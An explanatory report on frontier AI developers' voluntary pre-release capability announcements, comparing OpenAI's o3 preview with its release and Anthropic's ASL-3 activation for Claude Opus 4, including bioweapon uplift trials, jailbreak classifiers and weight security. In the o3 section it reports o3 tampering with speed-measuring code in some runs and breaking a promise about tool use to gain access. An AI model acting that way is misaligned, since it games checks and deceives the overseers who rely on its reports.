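# Voluntary announcements of frontier AI capabilities before release, since 2024

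## What counts as a voluntary pre-release announcement?

A voluntary pre-release announcement is a public statement by an AI company about what one of its models can do, or how dangerous the model may be, made before or at the model's general release and not clearly required by law. Several frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the highest capability achieved at the time) have made such statements since 2024. OpenAI published test scores for a model called o3 about four months before it released a model under that name. Anthropic described the hacking abilities of a model it had decided not to offer to the general public.

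Outsiders depend heavily on voluntary announcements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, found that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, test and use their most advanced models, especially those available only to a developer's own staff. Governments therefore have to decide whether to leave disclosure to the companies. A legal duty to disclose would change little if developers voluntarily told the public early, accurately and fully, but it would change more if they did so only when it suited them.

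An announcement must contain a capability finding, which is a developer's evidence that a model can do something significant, such as a benchmark score, a research result or the discovery of a dangerous ability. A chief executive's remark that next year's model will be astonishing does not qualify because it contains no such evidence.

### From training to release

Developers build a frontier model in several overlapping stages. They first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they run this data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the model picks up general patterns. In post-training, they refine the model with further examples and rewards for good answers, alternating between refining and testing until it meets their specifications.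 They then connect it to other software, such as a chat window, web search and filters against harmful requests, and deploy it internally, for their own staff and systems, or externally, for customers.

The developer knows things the public does not at every one of these stages, and it has expectations even before training starts. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists a planned model's expected capability level, and whether the model will come near a risk threshold, among the facts companies could share before a training run. During training, OpenAI runs safety tests to get "early and regular snapshots of a model's capabilities", according to its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), and Anthropic tests saved versions of its models in much the same way. A developer may therefore have good evidence of a new capability before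 the model is finished.

Companies often deploy a model internally well before they release it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety research group Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. It argues that the world's most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that develop them, and that some may never be released. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that the word "exclusively" makes this definition too narrow, because a model that writes a company's training code is doing sensitive internal work even if customers can also buy access to it. The broader definition matters for what a company ought to disclose, but for the timing of an announcement, the relevant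 period is when only staff have the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model with the hacking abilities, gives unusually clear dates for the period between internal use and public announcement. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use it widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic published the card six weeks later, on 7 April. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most worrying behaviour emerged only after the review, during monitored internal use. Anthropic also gave the model to external testers, including government organisations, so some outsiders learned of its abilities before the public did.

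The announcement lag runs from when a developer first observes a capability to when it tells the public. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has noted that a gap of weeks or months between the end of training and the public announcement is common. The lag can be longer if the first signs of the capability appear during training. The lead time runs from the announcement to the model's general release. A company that withholds a result for three months and then publishes it three months before release has both a long lag and a long lead time, so a long lead time does not prove that disclosure was prompt.

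### Safety frameworks, capability thresholds and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. In much of each policy, the company commits to applying certain protections if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability.

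A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers stronger protections. OpenAI's High level in biology covers a model that could meaningfully help novices, people with only basic relevant training, create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI has committed not to release such a model until it is confident that it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a tier of protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they are meant to make a model harder to use for catastrophic harm and to stop outsiders from stealing its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned.

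When developers make announcements about capability thresholds, they often commit to a level of caution without claiming that the model has the capability in question. Anthropic explained in 2025 that its policy required stronger protections for a model that reached a threshold and also for one that it could not yet safely place below the threshold. OpenAI wrote of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a 2026 model, that it was "treating this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry.

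Thresholds also differ between companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared how three leading developers treat hacking. OpenAI defines its High level by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the additional harm to expect, so the same model could cross the first and fall short of the second. Anthropic had no threshold for hacking because it had dropped the category from its framework in February 2026. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that a model "crossed no threshold" unless they know whose thresholds were used.

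A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Developers first publish many capability findings in these cards, often on the day of release.

### Four kinds of announcement

The statements that developers have made since 2024 fall into four kinds.

- A benchmark preview gives a model's test scores ahead of its release. On 20 December 2024 François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on the organisation's reasoning test, in a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced.
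- A threshold forecast is a warning that coming models will probably reach a dangerous level. On 18 June 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected its upcoming models to reach High capability in biology.
- A safeguard activation tells the public, at release, that a model carries stronger protections. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, although it had not determined that the model needed them.
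- A withheld-model report describes what a model can do while the developer keeps it from general use. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview is the main example, and research results from unreleased models, such as OpenAI's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, belong here too.

These announcements differ widely in lead time. A safeguard activation gives none, because the public learns of the danger and gets the model on the same day. A benchmark preview may come months before release. The lead time for a withheld model is open-ended, and the model may never go on general sale. A threshold forecast is the borderline case, because it may concern a model that does not exist yet. OpenAI's forecast counts because the company tied it to a defined level of danger and had been testing its models against that level.

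The incentives for announcing high scores and for announcing dangers also differ. High scores are good advertising when the company has nothing new to sell, which is a reason to check the accuracy of previews carefully. A warning that a model could help a novice build a weapon is less obviously good advertising, though investors and customers may still take it as a sign of a powerful product.

### Degrees of voluntariness

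A company can bind itself in several ways short of law, so the word "voluntary" covers a range.

At one end are announcements that a company has no obligation to make, such as OpenAI's preview of o3 and Anthropic's announcement that it would keep Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that this decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

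Other statements fulfil a promise in the developer's own framework. If Anthropic releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last general risk report, its policy requires it to publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. This constrains the company, but the company wrote the policy and can change it. Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether a company has kept such a promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers and found the commitments too vague to check in many places. A company that adopted every best practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

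A promise to governments is harder to withdraw quietly. The most important one dates from 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, to set thresholds beyond which risks would be intolerable, and to monitor how close its models came to them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

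The Seoul text is looser on announcements. The companies affirmed that they would "publicly report model or system capabilities", but only as one item in a list of current best practices, and without a deadline. A company that reports a capability a month after release has arguably kept its word. The companies also promised public transparency about how they carry out the rest, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". In those cases they should still share the details with trusted parties such as their home governments. Both exceptions are sensible, but each company decides when they apply, and the text sets no penalty for applying them broadly.

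Earlier promises to governments had a mixed record. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In the United States, companies had promised the Biden administration a public report on every significant new model they released. Yet Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1, according to *We need to know what's happening with AI* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Some people defended Google by arguing that the promise did not specify when the report was due, and the Seoul text leaves room for the same argument.

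At the least voluntary end, a law may require part of the statement, as newer rules in California and the European Union do for some information about frontier models. A single document can span the whole range. The card for Claude Mythos Preview contains tests that relate to Anthropic's compliance with regulation and a risk discussion of the kind the company's own policy prescribes. It also has a section of staff impressions of the model, which Anthropic chose to add for the first time. It therefore makes more sense to judge how voluntary each disclosure was than to label the whole document.

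### Timing, accuracy, outside verification and completeness

Four tests help to judge an announcement, whatever its kind.

Timing covers both the announcement lag and the lead time. Ideally, a developer announces a capability soon after noticing it and long enough before release for the people affected, such as biosecurity officials or the maintainers of important software, to prepare. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that the public deserves to hear closer to the time when a company notices a capability. Timing is poor when the public learns of a dangerous capability on release day or later, after months of internal use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, objects to such secrecy because theft, misuse by staff and misbehaviour by the model itself can all do harm before any customer has access. But METR does not ask for instant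 publication. Researchers who find a flaw in software commonly hold back the details for a while, and a developer may have equally good reasons to wait. A delay with a stated safety purpose should therefore count less against a developer than a delay without one.

An announcement is accurate if the released model performs as the developer said, under conditions the developer specified. It fails if the scores came from a different version, or from more computing power than an ordinary customer would buy. ARC Prize reported that OpenAI had confirmed differences between the o3 it released and the o3 in the preview. Early announcements are harder to make accurate because the developer may still change the model. Understating a danger is as much an error as overstating a skill. Even correct scores can mislead, because models often do better on tests than in practical work, a pattern that the *International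 AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Forecasts are hard to check unless they include a date. Google's warning, quoted by Transformer, that Gemini could reach a critical level in cybersecurity in the "next few months" gave a rough deadline, so it could be proved wrong. OpenAI's biology forecast about its "upcoming" models gave no date, which makes it much harder to fault.

Outside verification means that someone other than the company checked the finding. It is strongest when an independent body ran the test itself, or had enough access to repeat it, and can publish its findings without the developer's approval. At the other extreme, the public has only the company's word. Wildeford says AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework", and Anterola and colleagues observe that developers often judge their thresholds with internal tests that outsiders cannot easily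 check. Many announcements fall in between, with the developer bringing in outside testers but summarising their conclusions itself. The value of the check then depends on how much the testers saw and whether they were free to disagree in public.

A complete announcement covers the significant abilities and risks that the developer had found, including embarrassing results, and describes how the developer is already using the model. An announcement that reports an impressive score but omits the dangerous ability behind it is incomplete. Charnock and colleagues offer a useful checklist for disclosing internal use, which includes how far a developer's internal models exceed its public ones in areas such as hacking, how long those models work without human direction, and how the developer has tested its safeguards.

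Some omissions are proper. OpenAI said in its biology post that it was withholding details that could help bad actors get around its safeguards, and readers who know that something is missing, and why, are much better off than readers who don't. Undisclosed omissions are a harder problem, because outsiders can fault a company for them only if the missing facts later come out some other way.

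## Did the o3 that OpenAI released match the one it previewed?

The o3 that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025 was a different model from the one it had previewed on 20 December 2024, and it scored well below the preview on two prominent tests. OpenAI had called the December model an early version, so readers should have expected some changes. They also knew in December that the best scores had taken an enormous amount of computing power, but they learned only in April that customers would not get that much.

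### The preview and the release

OpenAI presented o3 and a smaller version, o3-mini, on 20 December 2024, the last of twelve days of product announcements. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*, Goldman (2024) called the announcements a "marketing blitz timed to the holiday season". Both models are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers can usually get better answers from such a model by letting it write more, or by having it try the same problem many times. They call the computing power used for this "test-time compute".

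In posts that appear in LatestLY's *Sam Altman-Run OpenAI Unveils o3 and o3-mini Models for Public Safety Testing* (2024), OpenAI gave results for "an early version of the next model" and said it planned to deploy o3 and o3-mini early in 2025. Willison, who took notes during the live stream, recorded that o3 scored 96.7% on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 83.3% for o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model.

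Customers could not use either model yet, but safety researchers could apply for access. According to an unofficial transcript on Coconote, chief executive Sam Altman said that "at this new level of capability" OpenAI wanted to add a step to its safety testing. VentureBeat reported that applicants had until 10 January 2025 to describe their past work and say which of the two models they wanted to test. OpenAI then chose among the applicants. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* described the programme as an addition to the company's formal testing and its work with the American and British safety institutes. Under the *Early Access Terms* (2024), researchers could use the models only for safety research, and OpenAI could change or cancel the service.

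OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025 and o3 in April. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 was immediately available to paying ChatGPT subscribers and to organisations using OpenAI's business products.

### How ARC Prize tested the preview

François Chollet created ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it has not seen before. The test consists of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Memorised facts should be of little use, because every puzzle has a different rule and none requires more than the basic notions that small children have, such as counting and the idea that objects persist.

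People find the puzzles easy. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the original private set. AI systems struggled with them for years (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024, *ARC Prize 2024*). GPT-3 scored zero. When ARC Prize gave the puzzles directly to later commercial models, GPT-4o scored 5% and an early version of o1 scored 18%. Systems that competitors had built specially for the test reached 55.5% by November 2024.

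ARC Prize tested the o3 preview on 100 "semi-private" puzzles. It has never published these puzzles, but some could have leaked because it has shown them to commercial models. OpenAI directed ARC Prize to test at two compute settings. The model scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, which took 172 times the compute. Only the lower score qualified for ARC Prize's public leaderboard, which limited how much compute an entry could use.

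The ARC-AGI score was probably the best-verified claim in the preview, because an outside body ran the test on puzzles it controlled, but readers could still read too much into it. When ARC Prize looked back at the 2020 competition, it found that entrants had together solved 49% of the private puzzles, all with variations on brute-force search. Chollet and colleagues also estimated that an existing method could reach 85% if it generated and checked about 100 million programs per puzzle, at a cost of millions of dollars. In the same month as the preview, they concluded that a score belongs to an approach "plus a compute budget" and means little without that budget.

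Outsiders have only rough estimates of what the previewed o3 cost to run on ARC Prize's puzzles, which people can often solve almost at once. ARC Prize first put the higher setting at about $3,000 per puzzle. By 3 April 2025 it had raised that estimate to nearly $30,000, according to *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025). *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives about $20,000 for the higher setting and $200 for the lower. In December 2025 ARC Prize used a figure of $4,500, in a post quoted in *GPT-5.2* (Willison, 2025). The estimates for the higher setting vary tenfold because OpenAI never sold the model, so outsiders had no price from which to calculate the cost.

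### What had changed by April

ARC Prize tested the released model within a week of its release. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. The medium score may be slightly low because o3 returned only 93 of the 100 answers and ARC Prize marked the rest wrong, but seven more correct answers would have raised it only to 60%. At high effort, o3 answered only 37 puzzles and got 82% of them right. ARC Prize refused to treat that result as a score because easier puzzles tended to come back first.

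OpenAI had confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 differed from the preview in more than the model itself. The preview had handled only text, while the released version could also take in images. OpenAI had tuned the released version for chat and other products. The product did not offer as much test-time compute as the preview had used, so users "should not expect identical results".

The last difference was in the training data. OpenAI said it had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the public o3 directly on the puzzles. ARC Prize publishes 400 puzzles for training and scores models on others, so this was not cheating, but it does complicate the claim that the preview was facing something new. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) later argued in *ARC Prize 2025* that the performance of reasoning models depends heavily on how well their training covers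 a subject, and that this creates new forms of contamination even when the scored puzzles stay private.

It is hard to say which change lowered the score most. The preview's 75.7% and the released o3's 53% come from different models, run on budgets that may have differed by a factor of eighty. The settings have confusingly similar names, but "low" for the preview meant about $200 of computing per puzzle, while the released o3 at medium effort cost about $2.50 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor test. The lower budget could plausibly account for most of the fall, but nobody outside OpenAI can check, because that would require running the old model at the new budget.

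The released o3 also scored 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at low effort and 2.9% at medium effort. Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% on that test as noise. These results are not evidence of a decline from the preview, which included no ARC-AGI-2 score because ARC Prize didn't introduce the test until March 2025. They do show that a near-human score on the first set of puzzles implied little about performance on a harder set in the same format. At least two ordinary people had solved each puzzle in the harder set.

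### The FrontierMath score

The preview's other striking result came from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI launched in November 2024 with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. Earlier models had solved about 2% of them. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said on the stream that o3 could exceed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings" (quoted in BusinessGhana). Epoch AI ran its own test of the released model and published a score of about 10% on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

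Here too, the two tests differed in several ways. OpenAI had probably used more computing power than Epoch, and it had tested on 180 problems where Epoch used a later set of 290. Candid.Technology quotes Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that the company had optimised the released model for cost, speed and general usefulness. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score, roughly in line with what Epoch later found, so the company had published a fair guide to the product. But Chen cited the higher score when he spoke, and that was the one that spread. A customer who chose o3 for its mathematics could have done better with o4-mini, a smaller, cheaper model that OpenAI released the same day and that beat o3 in Epoch's tests.

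The FrontierMath score had much weaker outside verification than the ARC-AGI-1 score. OpenAI had run the test itself and had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the benchmark's 300 core problems. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 still in preparation, whose solutions Epoch would withhold.

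Epoch's contract barred it from naming OpenAI as a sponsor without the company's permission. Epoch asked for permission before the benchmark's launch in November but received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. On 20 December it added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The footnote left out who owned the problems and who could see the answers, and many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know OpenAI was involved.

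None of this proves that OpenAI inflated the score. The company had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and it has denied using them to guide o3's development. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the reported figure was accurate but wrote that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the held-back problems. Epoch's later 10% result can't settle whether the December score was accurate, because it concerns a different model. But readers in December mistook a company's result on its own benchmark for a result on an independent one, and they had no way to know otherwise. In June 2026 Epoch also corrected errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, so neither the 25% nor the 10% is a precise measure of mathematical ability.

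### Early notice or an advertisement?

The preview was useful and accurate as a forecast of what paying customers would have by the end of 2025. It showed that reasoning models with enough test-time compute could solve puzzles that had defeated earlier models for five years. Chollet denied that o3 was human-level general intelligence, but he wrote at the time that its abilities were "new territory" and demanded "serious scientific attention". The cost per puzzle then fell quickly. In December 2025 ARC Prize verified a score of 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 per puzzle, which it calculated as a 390-fold gain in efficiency within a year.

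All of these scores are now out of date. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that reached 72.9% on the harder puzzles by February 2026. Claude Fable 5 has since scored 87% on the main FrontierMath problems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

The preview was a poor guide for prospective customers. OpenAI gave both models the same name and had told the public that it planned to deploy "these models", but nobody could ever buy the system that scored 87.5%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* rightly concluded that people should treat results from unpublished models with caution. OpenAI benefited from the December scores for four months before anyone outside the company could test the product against them.

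The case for early notice seems stronger to the extent that the public needs to know what AI can do, rather than what is for sale. ARC Prize ran its own test and published the heavy use of compute alongside the scores, and AI later progressed in the direction the preview had suggested. But OpenAI could have kept the benefit of early notice and avoided most of the confusion with little effort by giving the preview a separate name, explaining both FrontierMath figures, and publishing a list of changes and new scores on the same tests with the April release.

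A model may change between preview and release, including by gaining capabilities that matter for safety. The o3 released in April could browse the web, run code and analyse images, while the December preview worked only with text. A safety test of the December model would have missed any dangers those additions brought.

### What the preview left out about danger

In its December invitation to researchers, OpenAI noted that advanced reasoning models might pose "heightened risks" and encouraged them to build controlled demonstrations of how such models could cause significant harm without further safeguards. It also published a new method for training models to reason about its safety rules. But the preview included no results on biological weapons, hacking or autonomous action, and no risk rating for o3. The federal reporting duties then in force covered reports to the government, not to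 the public.

OpenAI published the first ratings for either model in January 2025, when it classified o3-mini as Medium risk overall under the version of its Preparedness Framework then in use. It published the main results for o3 on the day of the model's release. OpenAI (2025), the system card, placed o3 below the High level in all three categories the company tracked, but warned that several tests showed its models "on the cusp" of that level in biology. OpenAI had already given the same warning in the system card for another product, deep research.

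Given twelve attempts at each, o3 solved 59% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises, but it could not break into either of two simulated networks without being given part of the solution. METR estimated that o3 would succeed half the time at software and research tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, which was longer than METR had expected from past trends. In one experiment, METR asked o3 to make a program faster, and in 5 of 24 runs the model cheated by tampering with the code that measured the program's speed. Apollo Research found that o3 would promise not to use a certain tool in return for extra access, then use it anyway.

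OpenAI could not have published all of this in December, because the final model did not exist yet and METR had not introduced the method behind its estimate. But OpenAI ran dangerous-capability tests throughout the training of the released o3, so it may well have had early results for the preview too. It had already prepared benchmark charts for the unfinished model, and it could also have given a provisional rating with a warning that the model would change.

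Outside testers had less time with o3 than the four months between its preview and release suggest. METR tested earlier versions of o3 and o4-mini over 15 days, and OpenAI shared only some of its internal results. TechBriefly (2025), summarising other press reports, cited sources who said that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing to under a week. The two accounts may describe different groups of testers, but in either case the early announcement did not give testers much time with the model that customers would receive.

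## What did Anthropic disclose when it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4?

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections, after finding that it could no longer convincingly show that the model did not need them.

### The warning in February

Anthropic had warned the public three months earlier, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2, its baseline tier. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* put "a substantial probability" on the company's next model needing ASL-3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improved in every area of danger that Anthropic tested, and it had given people some help in trials that used stand-ins for weapons work. Before Anthropic decided to keep the model at ASL-2, one internal team reported on its dangerous abilities and a second team criticised the report over several rounds, instead of the usual one.

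The warning was a fairly good forecast. It specified a tier of protection and the model that might need it, so it could have turned out wrong. It also gave biosecurity officials about three months to prepare, although the need for that protection was then only a probability, not yet a finding.

After that release, Anthropic decided to protect its next top model under ASL-3 even if tests did not show a need. In its report on the activation, Anthropic explained that it wanted the protections ready before it might have to use them and expected to need practice. The activation is weaker evidence of danger than it may seem, because the company chose the protections before it finished testing the model.

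### The "cannot rule out" rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version that took effect eight days before Claude Opus 4's release, sets a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon. That help is measured against what the same people could have done with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year.

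1. Anthropic tests a model fully if it is notably more capable than the last model that went through full testing, or if six months of refinements have accumulated.
2. The testers try to show that the model is well below the threshold. They have to test versions without safety training, because an attacker might steal the model or trick it into ignoring that training, and they have to allow for improvements that outsiders could make after release.
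3. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the testers have made their case.
4. If they have, the model stays at ASL-2. If they have not, Anthropic "will act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold. It applies ASL-3 and checks that the model does not need the tier above.

The burden of proof thus falls on whoever says the model is safe. A model can be capable enough that Anthropic cannot rule out that it crosses the threshold, even though nobody can show that it does. The policy states in a footnote that this situation might last for "a substantial period".

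Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but it was confident that the model did not need ASL-4, the next tier up. It did rule out that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day under ASL-2, needed ASL-3.

In the announcement, Anthropic described the activation as proactive and said that its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. This was true, but it made the decision sound more optional than it was, because the policy required ASL-3 once the company could not rule out that the model needed it. The activation is best seen as Anthropic keeping a commitment, although the company itself judged whether the commitment applied.

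### The bioweapons evidence

The most important evidence came from a trial that tested whether the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic runs such trials because quiz scores don't measure how much more useful a model is than the internet, which would-be attackers already have.

Anthropic described the trial in the two models' system card. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic recruited the participants through two outside firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans against a detailed rubric.

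The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculates "uplift" by dividing a group's score by the control group's score, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an uplift of 1.53 on the same rubric. Every participant, with or without Claude, made critical errors.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered the result too close to settle the question. That was reasonable because the groups were so small. The control group's average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, and if its true average were 12%, the same Opus 4 score would mean an uplift above 5.

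The trial could not have shown an uplift of 5, the upper mark, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4. It could still help to clear a model.

The other tests gave mixed results.

| Test | Anthropic's marks | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial (uplift) | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant added risk from 5 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
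| First long virology task | Below 50% rules out the danger; above 80% rules it in | 55% | 83% |
| Second long virology task | As above | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

In the virology tasks, the models worked through long laboratory-planning problems on their own, using software tools. Opus 4 passed the upper mark on one of the two tasks. On the knowledge questions, it did no better than Sonnet 4 and slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though Anthropic warned that human grading made those scores unreliable. All three models beat the average expert on a separate test of practical virology, but Anthropic gave this little weight because a model it had already cleared for ASL-2 had done the same. More generally, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* reports that AI systems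 have quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind, so the tests no longer help much to tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the models over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon but still made errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

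These results support Anthropic's claim that it was uncertain, but they do not show that a novice with Opus 4 could have made a weapon. Carrying out a plan is much harder than writing one because it also requires materials, persistence and hands-on skill. Anthropic acknowledged that trials on paper are weak substitutes for real attempts.

The decision on Sonnet 4 is harder to follow. The model scored between the two thresholds on both virology tasks, a range in which Anthropic's own scheme called for further evaluation. The planning trial had used an earlier version that was "likely less capable" than the one released. Anthropic cleared the model based on the overall evidence, including Deloitte's view that it was much like Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That may well have been right, but it shows that the "cannot rule out" standard left the company a good deal of discretion.

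Anthropic said it withheld some thresholds and results because they were too sensitive to publish. It gave the full assessment to its outside testers. The term "CBRN" was also broader than Anthropic's own tests, which did not cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. For chemical risks it relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested the models for nuclear and radiological risks and gave Anthropic only high-level results, which the company does not publish.

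Even so, Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors did. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published a comparison of seven developers. *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of that comparison, listed this trial for Anthropic and none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI.

### What ASL-3 covers

The ASL-3 measures against misuse narrowly target "universal jailbreaks", which are ways of prompting a model that reliably get past its safeguards across many questions. Anthropic focused on these because it expected that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It did not try to block every isolated fact that someone could also find in a library.

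The main defence is a set of classifiers. These are separate language models that read what users type and what Claude writes, and stop the exchange if it falls into a forbidden category. To train them, Anthropic wrote a description of prohibited, borderline and harmless uses, and had a model generate examples of each. At release the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Slower monitoring systems look for jailbreaks that the classifiers missed, and outside firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Anthropic can exempt vetted organisations with a legitimate need.

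The measures against theft protect the model's weights, since a thief could use them to run the model without any classifiers. Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls. For example, employees need a second person's approval to access the weights, and that access expires. The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, a strict enough limit would make them slow to copy out and give the company a better chance of noticing the theft. Anthropic called its first version of this control preliminary.

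ASL-3 is meant to stop attacks by criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and governments, except when a government singles out Anthropic.

### What could an outsider check?

The classifiers were the safeguard outsiders could check best, because people could attack them. Anthropic invited researchers to try and offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of an internal document, also gives results from a public contest on an earlier version of the classifiers. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first of eight forbidden questions, only four got answers to all eight, and they needed an estimated 50 hours on average.

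Anthropic acknowledged limits to this evidence. The contest had used questions about chemical weapons, while the classifiers on Opus 4 guarded against biological ones. The new classifiers might also be easier to bypass because Anthropic had made them smaller and tuned them to block fewer harmless requests. Testers had already found a few jailbreaks that might work, and Anthropic said it had fixes for them.

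The security claims were much harder to verify. Anthropic held several standard certifications that required outside audits, but these cover a company's general security practices and do not show that the weights are safe from a skilled thief. The public had only Anthropic's word for the 100 controls and the limits on outbound data, and largely had to trust Anthropic about the planning trial too. Deloitte's grading gave the trial some independence, but nobody could repeat it without a version of Claude that had no safeguards.

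Anthropic also decided how to interpret the policy's requirement that protections be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. It took this to mean significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that others might reasonably read it more strictly. The policy commits Anthropic to an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the protections work.

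### Had Anthropic kept its earlier promises?

Critics accused Anthropic of changing its commitments shortly before it would have had to meet them. They had two complaints.

In its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would warn of it, before training a model that needed ASL-3. By May 2025 it had done so only in part. The policy then in force set the next threshold for biological danger at substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources, and Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against it. Critics were therefore wrong to say that the company had not defined the level at all. But the policy did not specify what protections ASL-4 would involve, and Anthropic described its work on the dangers at that level as "still preliminary".

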